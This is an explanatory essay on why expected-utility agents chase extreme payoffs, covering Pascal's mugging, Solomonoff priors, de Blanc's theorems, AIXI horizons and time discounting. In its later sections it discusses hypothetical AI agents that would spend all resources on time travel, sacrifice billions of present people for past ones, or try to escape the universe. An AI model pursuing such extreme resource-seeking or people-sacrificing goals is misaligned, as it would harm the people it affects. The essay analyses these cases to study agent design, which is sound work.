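# Discount rates and computation penalties as limits on an agent's pursuit of extreme payoffs

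## Why expected-utility maximisers chase extreme payoffs

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcome. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is to the agent, and a probability function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth 50, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should prefer it to a certain 4 but prefer a certain 6 to it.

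The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. If utilities are unbounded, some outcomes are so good or so bad that they dominate the expected-utility sum even at a tiny probability. An agent may then devote all its effort to possibilities that are almost certainly unreal. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. Some would give outcomes less weight the later they occur, and some would ignore very improbable ones. Others would penalise computation, either by assigning lower probability to hypotheses that take a lot of computing or by subtracting utility for the computation the agent itself uses.

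### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and its standard form is now a coin game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite fee for a single game, despite a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4.

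The expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game is an infinite sum that does not converge, meaning that it never settles on a finite value. Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 replied that extra money matters less to people the more they have, which makes the sum finite. Their reply fails if the prizes are units of utility instead of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every prize in the game is finite, so nobody can dismiss the puzzle by denying that infinite prizes exist. Doubting the offer does not help either, because any nonzero chance that it is genuine gives an infinite expected utility. The game requires someone to offer a series of growing prizes, but an agent with one well-known prior finds such series among its own hypotheses.

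### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

A prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could express. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs a stream of observations. The program length of a hypothesis, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces its predictions.

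*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains the prior through a random experiment: feed a universal computer a program chosen by fair coin flips, and take the probability that its output begins with the data in question. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) the formula reads

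P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with the string x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To predict the next symbol a, the agent divides P(xa) by P(x). Programs that contradict the observations drop out and the rest keep their relative weights. One could also count only the shortest program for each output, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that the two schemes agree up to a constant factor.

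No computer can carry out this sum, since it ranges over infinitely many programs, but theorists use it as an ideal. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner published in 2000, picks the actions with the highest expected reward under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on its measure of intelligence.

The prior is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. It doesn't depend on how long a program runs or how large its output is. Two programs of the same length have the same weight, even if one halts at once and the other fills a universe with people before it halts.

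### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) turns this gap into a thought experiment. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The stranger offers no evidence.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A double arrow repeats the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. That number has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰). The stranger's number has a fourth arrow, so 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), which is far larger still, but a few lines of code can define it completely.

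Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is less simple than it sounds. A full program for it would have to specify a world outside this one, enough computing power there, and an operator in contact with the victim. These details lengthen the program and make its prior very small, but nowhere near as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large. Even if the prior were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky writes that the utility a program describes "can grow much faster than its prior probability shrinks".

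The busy beaver game shows how extreme this growth can be. Tibor Radó invented the game in 1962 as a search for the simple computing machine that runs longest before it halts, given a fixed number of rules. The best machine with five rules halts after 47,176,870 steps. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported a machine with six rules that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, and the Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(6)*, a record page kept by an online community, still listed it as the champion in November 2026. A five-rule machine takes about 46 bits to write down as a bare table of instructions, and a six-rule machine takes about 58. The extra 12 bits cut a program's weight by a factor of about 4,000, but they raise the longest known running time from 47 million steps to a number that nobody could write out in digits.

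Some readers of the 2007 post immediately objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if the victim pays, so the two possibilities cancel. Critics of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God, often argue similarly that the infinite rewards of many possible gods offset one another. With finite numbers, however, the cancellation would have to be exact. An agent that calculates program lengths has no reason to arrive at two identical probabilities, and when the stakes are 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, the slightest difference outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

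Another reader suggested that anyone who can imagine a payoff of 3↑↑↑↑3 can equally imagine a probability of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Someone in the thread replied that an agent cannot choose its probabilities to suit the case. They have to come from some procedure, and one based on program length does not produce a probability that small. A third suggestion, that each further death matters less than the one before, has the same answer as Cramér's point about money. The stranger can state the threat in units of the victim's own utility, and then only a ceiling on utility blocks it.

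The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), without needing a prior over programs or up-arrows. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal doubts that the man has so much, so at this stage he lowers the probability enough to offset the larger payoff.

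The mugger then offers utility instead, saying he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of it. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers and will use them to keep his promise, whatever it is, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). After hearing this, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so he expects to gain 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days in return for one, and he hands over the wallet. He loses because he committed to a probability before he heard the size of the prize. He had also told the mugger that his utility is unbounded, that he is not averse to risk and that he does not discount the future, which the mugger says makes things easier.

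### How many bits offset a payoff

Bostrom's sum is too small to trouble an agent with a Solomonoff prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he would happily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random person controlling the simulation we live in. Counting bits shows how large a payoff must be before the difficulty starts.

A hypothesis that takes 20 extra bits to specify has a prior probability lower by a factor of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. To bring it back to roughly even odds, the agent needs evidence about a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ordinary observations can provide evidence this strong. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results has good reason to believe that exact sequence occurred, even though its prior probability was about one in a million.

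Now suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a story that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a prior small enough to bring the expected gain below one life. Specifying a higher universe and an operator with his own mind plausibly takes many more bits than that, so the agent can refuse the offer.

A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset a googolplex of lives, the story would need about 3.3 googols of bits. Yudkowsky rounds this to a googol, which is still a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. The story is far less complicated than that, and going from a googol to a googolplex adds only a handful of bits to the program because it takes just one more exponentiation. The prior falls only exponentially with program length, so it cannot offset a payoff built from two exponentials. Offsetting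 3↑↑↑3 lives would require a number of bits that is itself a tower of threes, only one layer shorter.

Pascal's mugging does not cover every high-stakes case, because high stakes alone do not make a probability low. Yudkowsky complains that people began to use the name for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability. Quantities on the scale of the visible universe, about 10⁸⁰, are small enough for the Solomonoff prior to handle.

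### The trouble without a mugger

One commenter on the 2007 post observed that an agent can face the same problem without a stranger, by wondering whether one of its own actions decides the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky regrets not having made this clear from the start and attributes the problem to the expected-utility sum.

To predict, an agent averages the predictions of all hypotheses by weight. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so each contributes at most its weight and the sum converges. To decide, the agent averages utilities, which have no such limit. Hypotheses in which an act affects 3↑↑4 people contribute more to the sum than everyday ones, and those with 3↑↑5 people contribute more still, because the utilities grow faster than the weights shrink. There is no last term, so the sum never converges.

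The notes *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* give perhaps the simplest argument for why expected-utility maximisers chase extreme payoffs. Consider a program that first prints every observation the agent has made so far, stored verbatim. It then computes m↑↑↑m for some whole number m and simulates one long happy human life that many times. The printing and simulating parts have a fixed length of C bits, which may be huge, and stating m takes about log₂ m more bits, so the program's weight is about 2^(−C)/m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the program contributes 2^(−C) × (m↑↑↑m)/m to the expected utility. Without the constant 2^(−C), this term is 1 for m = 1, 2 for m = 2, and a third of 3↑↑↑3 for m = 3, which would outweigh the constant even if C were a billion. The sum over all m diverges whatever the agent does, and no observation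 counts against these programs, because each reproduces the whole past by construction.

The notes assume a morality in which identical happy lives add up without limit. They also assume a distinction between the part of a computation that is a real world and the part that is only a workspace. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, had already proved more general results that don't depend on either assumption.

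### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number, representing the agent's action, and returns another whole number. The agent has seen the outputs for finitely many inputs, and it assigns a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with them. These probabilities may be uncomputable, but a computable rule must be able to take the text of a program and return a positive lower bound on the probability of the function it computes. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition because an n-bit program guarantees its function a weight of at least 2⁻ⁿ. The agent's utility function over outputs is computable and unbounded.

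Suppose k is an input that the agent has not tried, and all possible programs are numbered. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on k, leaving out programs that never halt. De Blanc compares B to the busy beaver numbers. Like them, B is larger than every computable function f at infinitely many values of x.

The proof is by contradiction. If B exceeded f only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that some program, numbered p, outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

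De Blanc then converts the programs with record outputs into hypotheses about the environment. Each hypothesis repeats the known results on the inputs already tried, so it fits everything the agent has seen. On every other input, it returns the first number whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record output, so on input k the utility is at least B in absolute value. The conversion is a mechanical rewriting of program text, so the lower limit on the new hypothesis's probability is still computable, and so is the reciprocal of that limit. B exceeds this reciprocal for infinitely many k, and each time it does, the hypothesis's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1 in absolute value. The expected-utility sum therefore cannot converge, because the terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero. Since bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, a computable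 utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's theorem applies only to priors with a computable lower limit. This requirement excludes a prior that divides each hypothesis's weight by the utility on offer, because finding that utility requires running the program, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever halt. A prior that penalises programs for their running time falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, so the theorem leaves open whether such a prior would restore convergence.

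Two years later, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc moved to a setting closer to that of AIXI. The agent and environment take turns forever, with the agent acting and the environment returning a perception. The agent follows a policy, a rule that determines each action from the history so far. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Suppose a program can read the beginning of a sequence and compute a guaranteed lower bound on its utility, and these bounds can be arbitrarily large. De Blanc shows that the expected utility of every policy is then either +∞ or undefined. If utility is instead unbounded below in the same sense, expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined.

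For any target utility, a search program finds a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much, and an environment plays the string back to the agent like a recording. The targets come from a function that grows like B. The playback ignores the agent's actions, so no policy avoids the divergence. Experience doesn't prevent it either, because the recording begins with what the agent has already perceived, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the past with certainty. Comparing two policies by their difference under each hypothesis would have the same problem, since an environment that plays the recording for only one of them is just as easy to write.

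De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. First, utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem would no longer apply, though a similar one might. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends on perceptions the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to supposing that people care about how their family appears to them and not about their family. Second, utility could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility, though hardly anyone has such goals. Third, the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, leaving out some computable environments. Fourth, utility could be bounded, which de Blanc calls perhaps the simplest approach.

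Standard AIXI already bounds utility through time discounting. It adds up rewards from a limited range, each multiplied by a weight for its date, and the weights have a finite total, so no history can be worth more than a fixed amount. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require utility to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function is bounded, so their more general agents also have bounded utility.

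They also give an example in which utility has a ceiling but no policy is best. An agent may press a button once, at any time t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward never reaches 1, so every policy has a finite value, but waiting one more step always increases the reward.

### Where a cure can act, and how to judge it

Several methods can limit the influence of extreme payoffs on an expected-utility maximiser. Time discounting gives less weight to later payoffs, and a probability threshold excludes those that are too unlikely. A prior can penalise hypotheses that take more running time or memory to compute, an idea that Yudkowsky floated in a 2007 post and called a hack. The agent can also subtract a penalty for the time and memory it spends deliberating, or decide in advance how much time to spend on such scenarios, as a commenter on the same post proposed. The main alternatives are to bound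 utility directly or to lower a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of others the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true.

Three tests help to compare these remedies. The most basic is whether expected utility converges. If every option has infinite or undefined expected utility, the agent has no grounds for choosing any of them, even in decisions unrelated to Pascal's mugging.

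An agent whose expected utilities converge can still behave very oddly. Bostrom's Pascal multiplies one finite promise by one probability and still hands over his wallet, and he would do the same if his utility had a ceiling somewhere above 10¹⁸ happy days. So a cure must also make the agent refuse the mugger while it continues to insure its house, save for old age and take real large-scale dangers seriously. It would be just as absurd to secure the refusal by making the agent indifferent to every small risk, or to everything after next year.

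The last test is whether the agent can still learn surprising truths. In Yudkowsky's 2013 essay, a mugger's victim assigns a prior of one in a googolplex to ever being able to help a googolplex people. He refuses to pay even after the mugger tears open the sky, because overcoming that prior would take about a googol bits of evidence and human eyes transmit only about a million bits a second. A colleague later finds simple equations that account for dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could one day create about a googolplex people, so the victim has to reject them too.

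## Discounting by date: what it bounds and what it leaves unbounded

In the standard form of time discounting, called exponential or geometric discounting, the agent has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies an outcome's utility by γ once for each period of delay. Utility that arrives now counts in full, and utility that arrives k periods from now counts γᵏ times as much. If uₖ is the utility of period k, the agent values a whole future at

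u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

Economists usually quote a discount rate r instead of the discount factor γ = 1/(1 + r). A rate of 5% a year corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.952.

If no period can bring a payoff of more than u, the discounted total is at most S = u(1 + γ + γ² + …). Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = u and S = u/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 the maximum is 20u, so an eternity of the best possible periods is worth only as much as twenty of them now. By the same reasoning, if no period can be worse than −u, no threat can bring the total below −20u.

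Most of this value lies close to the present. With γ = 0.95, the first 14 periods carry half the total weight. In an example from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, a reward of 0.7 that lies 100 steps away shrinks to just over 0.004, which matches γ = 0.95. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon as the number of periods after which later rewards can change the total by no more than a chosen amount. They keep rewards between 0 and 1 and multiply the sum by 1 − γ, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, an agent with γ = 0.95 can ignore everything beyond the 90th period and be wrong by at most 0.01.

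### Pure time preference and other reasons to discount

An agent has a pure time preference if it cares less about later utility simply because it is later. An hour of pain next year matters less to such an agent than an identical hour today, even if both are certain. People also discount for other reasons, and the reason affects whether the bound holds.

Interest is one reason to discount future money. At 5% a year, $100 today grows to $105 in a year, so someone with no time preference should still take $100 now over $104 in a year. Interest lowers the present value of future money but doesn't reduce the weight of future happiness.

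Hazard is another reason to discount. If an agent survives each period with probability γ, it has a γᵏ chance of surviving k periods, and its expected utility follows the discounting formula exactly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) introduces the exponential discount through this example. A person might also prefer a dollar now to a promise of $1.10 next year because the promise may fail. Bostrom's Pascal already includes that doubt in his one chance in 10¹⁶, so he would count it twice if he also discounted for it.

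Discounting for interest, hazard or doubtful delivery depends on facts about the world, which an agent can be unsure of. Suppose an agent believes that it has a 95% chance of surviving each year, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that nothing will ever kill it. If each year of life is worth 1, the unlikely case adds a millionth to the expected total every year, forever, so the total has no limit. Pure time preference avoids this problem because it is part of the utility function and applies under every hypothesis. A guaranteed bound therefore requires the agent to value later payoffs less simply because they are later.

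### The case for discounting as a cure

Discounting makes endless futures comparable. Without it, one unit of utility per period forever and two units per period forever both add up to infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second. With γ = 0.95, they are worth 20 and 40. Discounting can also create a best policy where none existed. In Wyeth and Hutter's button example, waiting always increases the reward because they don't discount. With γ = 0.95 and the present as time 0, pressing the button at time t is worth 0.95ᵗ(1 − 1/t), which peaks at about 0.62 when t = 5, so the agent presses it then.

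Discounting also reduces the value of distant rewards enough to defeat one version of Pascal's mugging. Pascal does not discount in *Pascal's Mugging*, and neither does his descendant in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. Suppose Pascal discounted future happiness by a factor of 0.95 a year. The mugger offers him 10¹⁸ extra happy days, but he can only live them one at a time. Even an endless life of happy days would be worth at most about 365 × 20 = 7,300 happy days to him now. If the mugger has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of delivering, Pascal's expected gain is less than a trillionth of a happy day, too little for him to hand over his wallet.

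Poor foresight gives an agent a reason to spend less effort on predicting distant events, but not to put a permanent discount into its utility function. An agent that predicts the far future badly may lose little by ignoring it, but it loses more as its predictions improve. Chess programs are a partial example. Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that they often look only a fixed number of moves ahead and use a rough estimate for the rest of the game. A program with little computing power may miss a winning sacrifice because the benefit lies beyond the last position it examines. But its goal is still to win, whether in five moves or fifty, and with a faster processor it would look further. Poor foresight also does little to protect an agent from the mugger, who only needs the agent to give the payoff a small probability, not to forecast it accurately.

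### Horizons in AIXI

AIXI maximises expected reward, but the Solomonoff prior does not determine how far ahead it should look. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the model's only significant arbitrariness. In each cycle of action and perception, AIXI receives a reward between 0 and some maximum r. If the agent knows that it will run for m cycles, it can simply add up its rewards, which total at most m × r. Its designers seldom know m in advance, since they will probably run a good system for longer than a bad one.

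Simply letting the agent's lifetime, m, go to infinity does not work. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn k² days of holiday by working k days in a row, and that gets reward only on holidays. If it will live for 420 days, its best plan is to work for 20 days and then rest for 400. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give it only 280 days of rest. The longer its life, the longer it should work first. Hutter concludes that "Immortal agents are lazy", because an agent with an infinite life can put off its holiday forever and never receive any reward.

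An exponential discount makes the agent take its holiday, because each further day of work also lowers the value of everything that follows. Hutter had already considered this remedy in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He found that expected reward then converges as the horizon goes to infinity if undiscounted rewards are bounded, but he objected that "Every damping introduces a time-scale". With γ = 0.95 the time-scale is 1/(1 − γ) = 20 cycles, and someone has to choose it. In his 2006 paper, Hutter estimates that such an agent cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. A horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. *Universal Intelligence* also rejects a fixed horizon, because a measure of general intelligence should not depend on a number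 that someone picked.

Hutter's later paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* therefore replaces the fixed horizon with any series of weights that has a finite sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a discount function as any such series. Some non-exponential series let the horizon lengthen as the agent ages. No series is uniquely correct, and *From AGI to ASI* still lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among the things that AIXI's designer must specify.

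With bounded rewards, any of these choices makes AIXI's expected utility converge, but convergence alone does not make the agent refuse a mugger. Hutter wondered in 2003 whether the horizon might hardly matter as long as it is very large and simple to describe, and suggested 2^(2¹⁶) cycles as an example. If each reward is at most 1, a lifetime of maximum rewards would then be worth 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The agent would value an offer of that size at less than a single reward of 1 only if it gave the offer a probability below 2⁻⁶⁵⁵³⁶. AIXI gives a program of 65,536 bits a prior weight of 2⁻⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and a program of that length, eight kilobytes, can describe a mugger with magical powers in fair detail. A shorter horizon would protect the agent better but would make it shortsighted in everything else.

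### Payoffs that grow

The ceiling of u/(1 − γ) depends on the assumption that no period brings more than u. Suppose instead that utility starts at u and grows at a rate g per period, as it might in a civilisation with a rising population. Period k then contributes u(1 + g)ᵏ before discounting and u[γ(1 + g)]ᵏ afterwards. The sum converges only if γ(1 + g) is below 1, in which case it is

u / (1 − γ(1 + g)).

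With γ = 0.95, growth of 3% a period raises the total from 20u to about 47u, and growth of 5% raises it to 400u. The total becomes infinite when growth reaches 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.26%, because every period then contributes the same amount after discounting. At 6%, each period contributes more than the one before it.

Endless growth at 6% may be physically impossible, but an expected-utility maximiser can ignore that future only by giving it probability zero. Even at one chance in a trillion, it contributes infinite expected utility. A stronger discount raises the critical growth rate (to about 11% for γ = 0.9) but doesn't remove it. Short programs can also describe growth faster than any exponential, such as a future in which period k contains k↑↑k happy people, and no discount factor above zero makes the discounted sum converge.

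### Payoffs that arrive soon

A mugger can offer a huge payoff without waiting for it to grow. Bostrom's mugger promises to deliver tomorrow, and at a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a one-day delay lowers the value of a payoff by about 0.014%. Discounting protected Pascal in the case above only because the happy days had to follow one another. If the mugger could fit them all into tomorrow, or give them to 10¹⁸ different people, the expected value would again favor handing over the wallet.

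Longer delays do not help much, because the mugger can raise the offer to compensate. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a payoff's weight falls by a factor of ten about every 45 years. Reducing a googolplex of lives to the weight of one life would take about 45 googol years. Discounting has the same weakness as the Solomonoff prior, because both reduce weight only exponentially.

Discounting by date cannot make an infinite expected utility finite when every possible payoff falls on the same date, because it multiplies them all by the same positive constant. Suppose the prizes in a St. Petersburg game are in units of utility and are all due on the same day a thousand years from now. The discount multiplies each prize by 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The expected utility is then 5 × 10⁻²³ × (1 + 1 + 1 + …), which is still infinite.

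Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, apply the same test to a constant factor in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal gives a promise of n days a probability of 1 in 10⁶ × (n + 1,000). The mugger's boss then adds 2ⁿ further muggers who silently promise the same n days, which cancels the 1/2ⁿ chance that Pascal gave to an offer of that size. This leaves a sum whose terms, n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)), rise towards one millionth instead of shrinking to zero. Pascal finds the story about the extra muggers crazy and divides the whole sum by 1,000 quadrillion. The sum still does not converge, nor would it if he divided by a fixed discount.

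Discounting helps if larger prizes take longer to arrive. Suppose the coin in the St. Petersburg game can be flipped only once a year and the player collects the prize right after the first heads. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a prize that requires n flips contributes 0.95ⁿ to the expected utility instead of 1, and the sum is 0.95/0.05 = 19. But if the prizes tripled with each flip instead of doubling, each term would be 1.425 times the one before and the sum would diverge again. De Blanc's first theorem, about an agent that takes a single action, involves no dates, so there is no delay to discount.

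### Whose clock counts

Discounting the simulated deaths that Yudkowsky's mugger threatens requires choosing a clock to date them by. The computer might exist in a universe where it can run the whole program in what its operator would call a second. All the deaths would then fall within one period on the operator's clock, so they would all get the same discount.

The agent could instead discount by the simulated people's own clocks. If each person would otherwise have had 80 happy years, a yearly factor of 0.95 reduces the value of each life to about 20 years, which divides the total value of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives by about four. A single clock for the whole simulation would reduce the total further if the people lived one after another, since later generations would count for less, but the operator can let them all live at once.

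AIXI measures time in its own interaction cycles. A faster computer could give it more cycles per second, but each cycle would bring another factor of γ and a reward of at most r, so with γ = 0.95 the total could never exceed 20r. The agent's patience does depend on its hardware, because if γ stays fixed per cycle and the cycles become a thousand times shorter, its horizon in calendar time also becomes a thousand times shorter. Discounting by cycle bounds the payoff only because AIXI cares about its own rewards. If an agent cared about the simulated people instead, 3↑↑↑↑3 of them could be at stake within a single cycle, where discounting between cycles would not limit their total value.

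### How much the bound on each period contributes

Even without a discount, a limit of u on each period's utility caps what a Pascal's mugger can deliver tomorrow and gives a St. Petersburg game with all its prizes on one date a finite expected utility. Only endless streams can still add up to infinite utility, which either a discount or a finite lifespan would prevent. A discount alone makes some endless streams summable but doesn't bound the payoff on a single date, so the limit provides nearly all the protection against Pascal's mugging. Together, the limit and a discount factor of γ cap lifetime utility at u/(1 − γ), so combining them is one way of having bounded utility.

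The size of the yearly limit also matters. If Pascal must give up one happy day for a one in 10¹⁶ chance of the payoff, he is safe if his lifetime ceiling is below 10¹⁶ happy days. With γ = 0.95 a year, that means a limit below 5 × 10¹⁴ happy days for each year. If he cares only about his own happy days, his yearly limit is 365 or 366. An agent that adds up the happiness of everyone who exists has no such natural limit, and its discount factor doesn't help to set one.

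## What a time-discounting agent comes to want

With γ = 0.95, exponential discounting gives each year 5% less weight than the year before it. The formula also applies to past years, which get more weight the further back they are. *Against discount rates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) credits Carl Shulman with the objection that an AI with a 5% discount rate would therefore have a nearly infinite incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, perhaps by hunting for wormholes that end in the past. The objection applies only to pure time preference, not to discounting for interest or hazard.

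### Weights on the past

A year n years ahead has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, so a year n years back has a weight of 1/0.95ⁿ. Yudkowsky's example is Giordano Bruno, who was burned at the stake in 1600, 408 years before the post. Since 1/0.95⁴⁰⁸ is about 1.227 billion, an agent with this preference would burn some 1.2 billion people alive in 2008 to save Bruno. (Dividing by 1.05 for each year instead gives about 442 million.) Bruno's weight rises each year, and by 2026 it had reached about 3.1 billion people. Similarly, one person tortured today counts as much as 169 people tortured a century from now, or a googol people tortured 4,490 years from now.

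The ceiling of u/(1 − γ) on total utility covers only the present and the future. If the agent can also affect the last N years, the ceiling rises to u/(γᴺ(1 − γ)), which grows without limit as N does. An event at the beginning of the universe, 13.8 billion years ago, would have about 10 to the power of 307 million times the weight of one today. A mugger who claims to own a time machine can therefore offer to save one person who died 10,000 years ago instead of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, because the agent values that one person as much as 6 × 10²²² people today. Specifying a date n years ago takes about log₂ n bits, so the Solomonoff prior falls only about as fast as 1/n while the weight grows exponentially. If the agent gives any probability to a past without a beginning, its expected utilities fail to converge, which is the problem discounting was meant to prevent.

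One commenter replied that the agent would not bother if it knew how hopeless time travel was, since a discounter has less time than anyone to waste on fantasies. This holds only if the agent is certain that time travel is impossible. If it gives a time machine one chance in a trillion of working, a 539-year trip to save one person is worth one life today. Going back a further 445 years would justify sacrificing all eight billion people now alive. Another commenter cited a financial argument that time travel is impossible, because investors who could exploit it would drive interest rates to zero. Positive interest rates are some evidence against time machines, but even if they made one a million times less likely, the agent could compensate by aiming 270 years further back.

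The agent may not need a time machine to fulfil the wishes of people in the past because, as a commenter pointed out, those who wanted to be remembered and revered can still have that wish fulfilled today. An agent that discounts a fulfilled wish according to when the wisher lived would value tending the grave of someone who died 4,490 years ago a googol times as much as the same service to a living person. The commenter's point was that people do very little for their ancestors, which suggests that human preferences don't give people more weight the longer ago they lived.

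Agents without a discount may also want to travel back in time. If resources can grow by 5% a year, an agent that starts 408 years earlier ends up with 442 million times as much, and one commenter asked whether such an agent would therefore put everything into time travel. Its incentive would be strong but limited. At 5% a year, a single atom's worth of resources would grow to the 10⁸⁰ atoms of the visible universe in under 3,800 years. A longer head start would then add little, whereas the weight a discounting agent gives to earlier times grows without limit the further back it goes.

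Another reader asked whether an AI that does not discount the future would have an infinite incentive to escape the universe before the universe runs out of usable energy. It seems that it would, so removing the discount does not eliminate extreme payoffs. But this does not make discounting a solution to them.

Changing the weights on the past is a more promising reply. A comment on the forum post *Rationalists don't care about the future* suggests weights that do not shift with the present. Suppose an agent gives no weight to anything before the day it was switched on, and discounts every later day by its distance from that day. Its total utility then stays below u/(1 − γ) even if it can revisit its own past. Its priorities still drift, because after 408 years of operation its first day counts 1.2 billion times as much as the present. An agent could also give zero weight to everything before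 the current moment, but it would have no reason to use a time machine to undo yesterday's disaster. AIXI escapes the objection because it discounts by its own cycles, so the rewards of a trip to 1600 would arrive in later cycles and get the usual discount.

### Neglect of the far future

Suppose an asteroid will kill eight billion people in 1,000 years unless the agent acts now. With γ = 0.95, the agent weighs those deaths together as about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of one death today. If a life lasts 80 years, it would give up about a thousandth of a second of one present life to prevent the impact. Yudkowsky's own example is a civilisation that has spread through the Milky Way in 100,000 years, which the agent weighs at about 10^(−2,227) relative to our planet today. Even if every atom in the visible universe were a person by then, together they would not count as a noticeable fraction of one person now.

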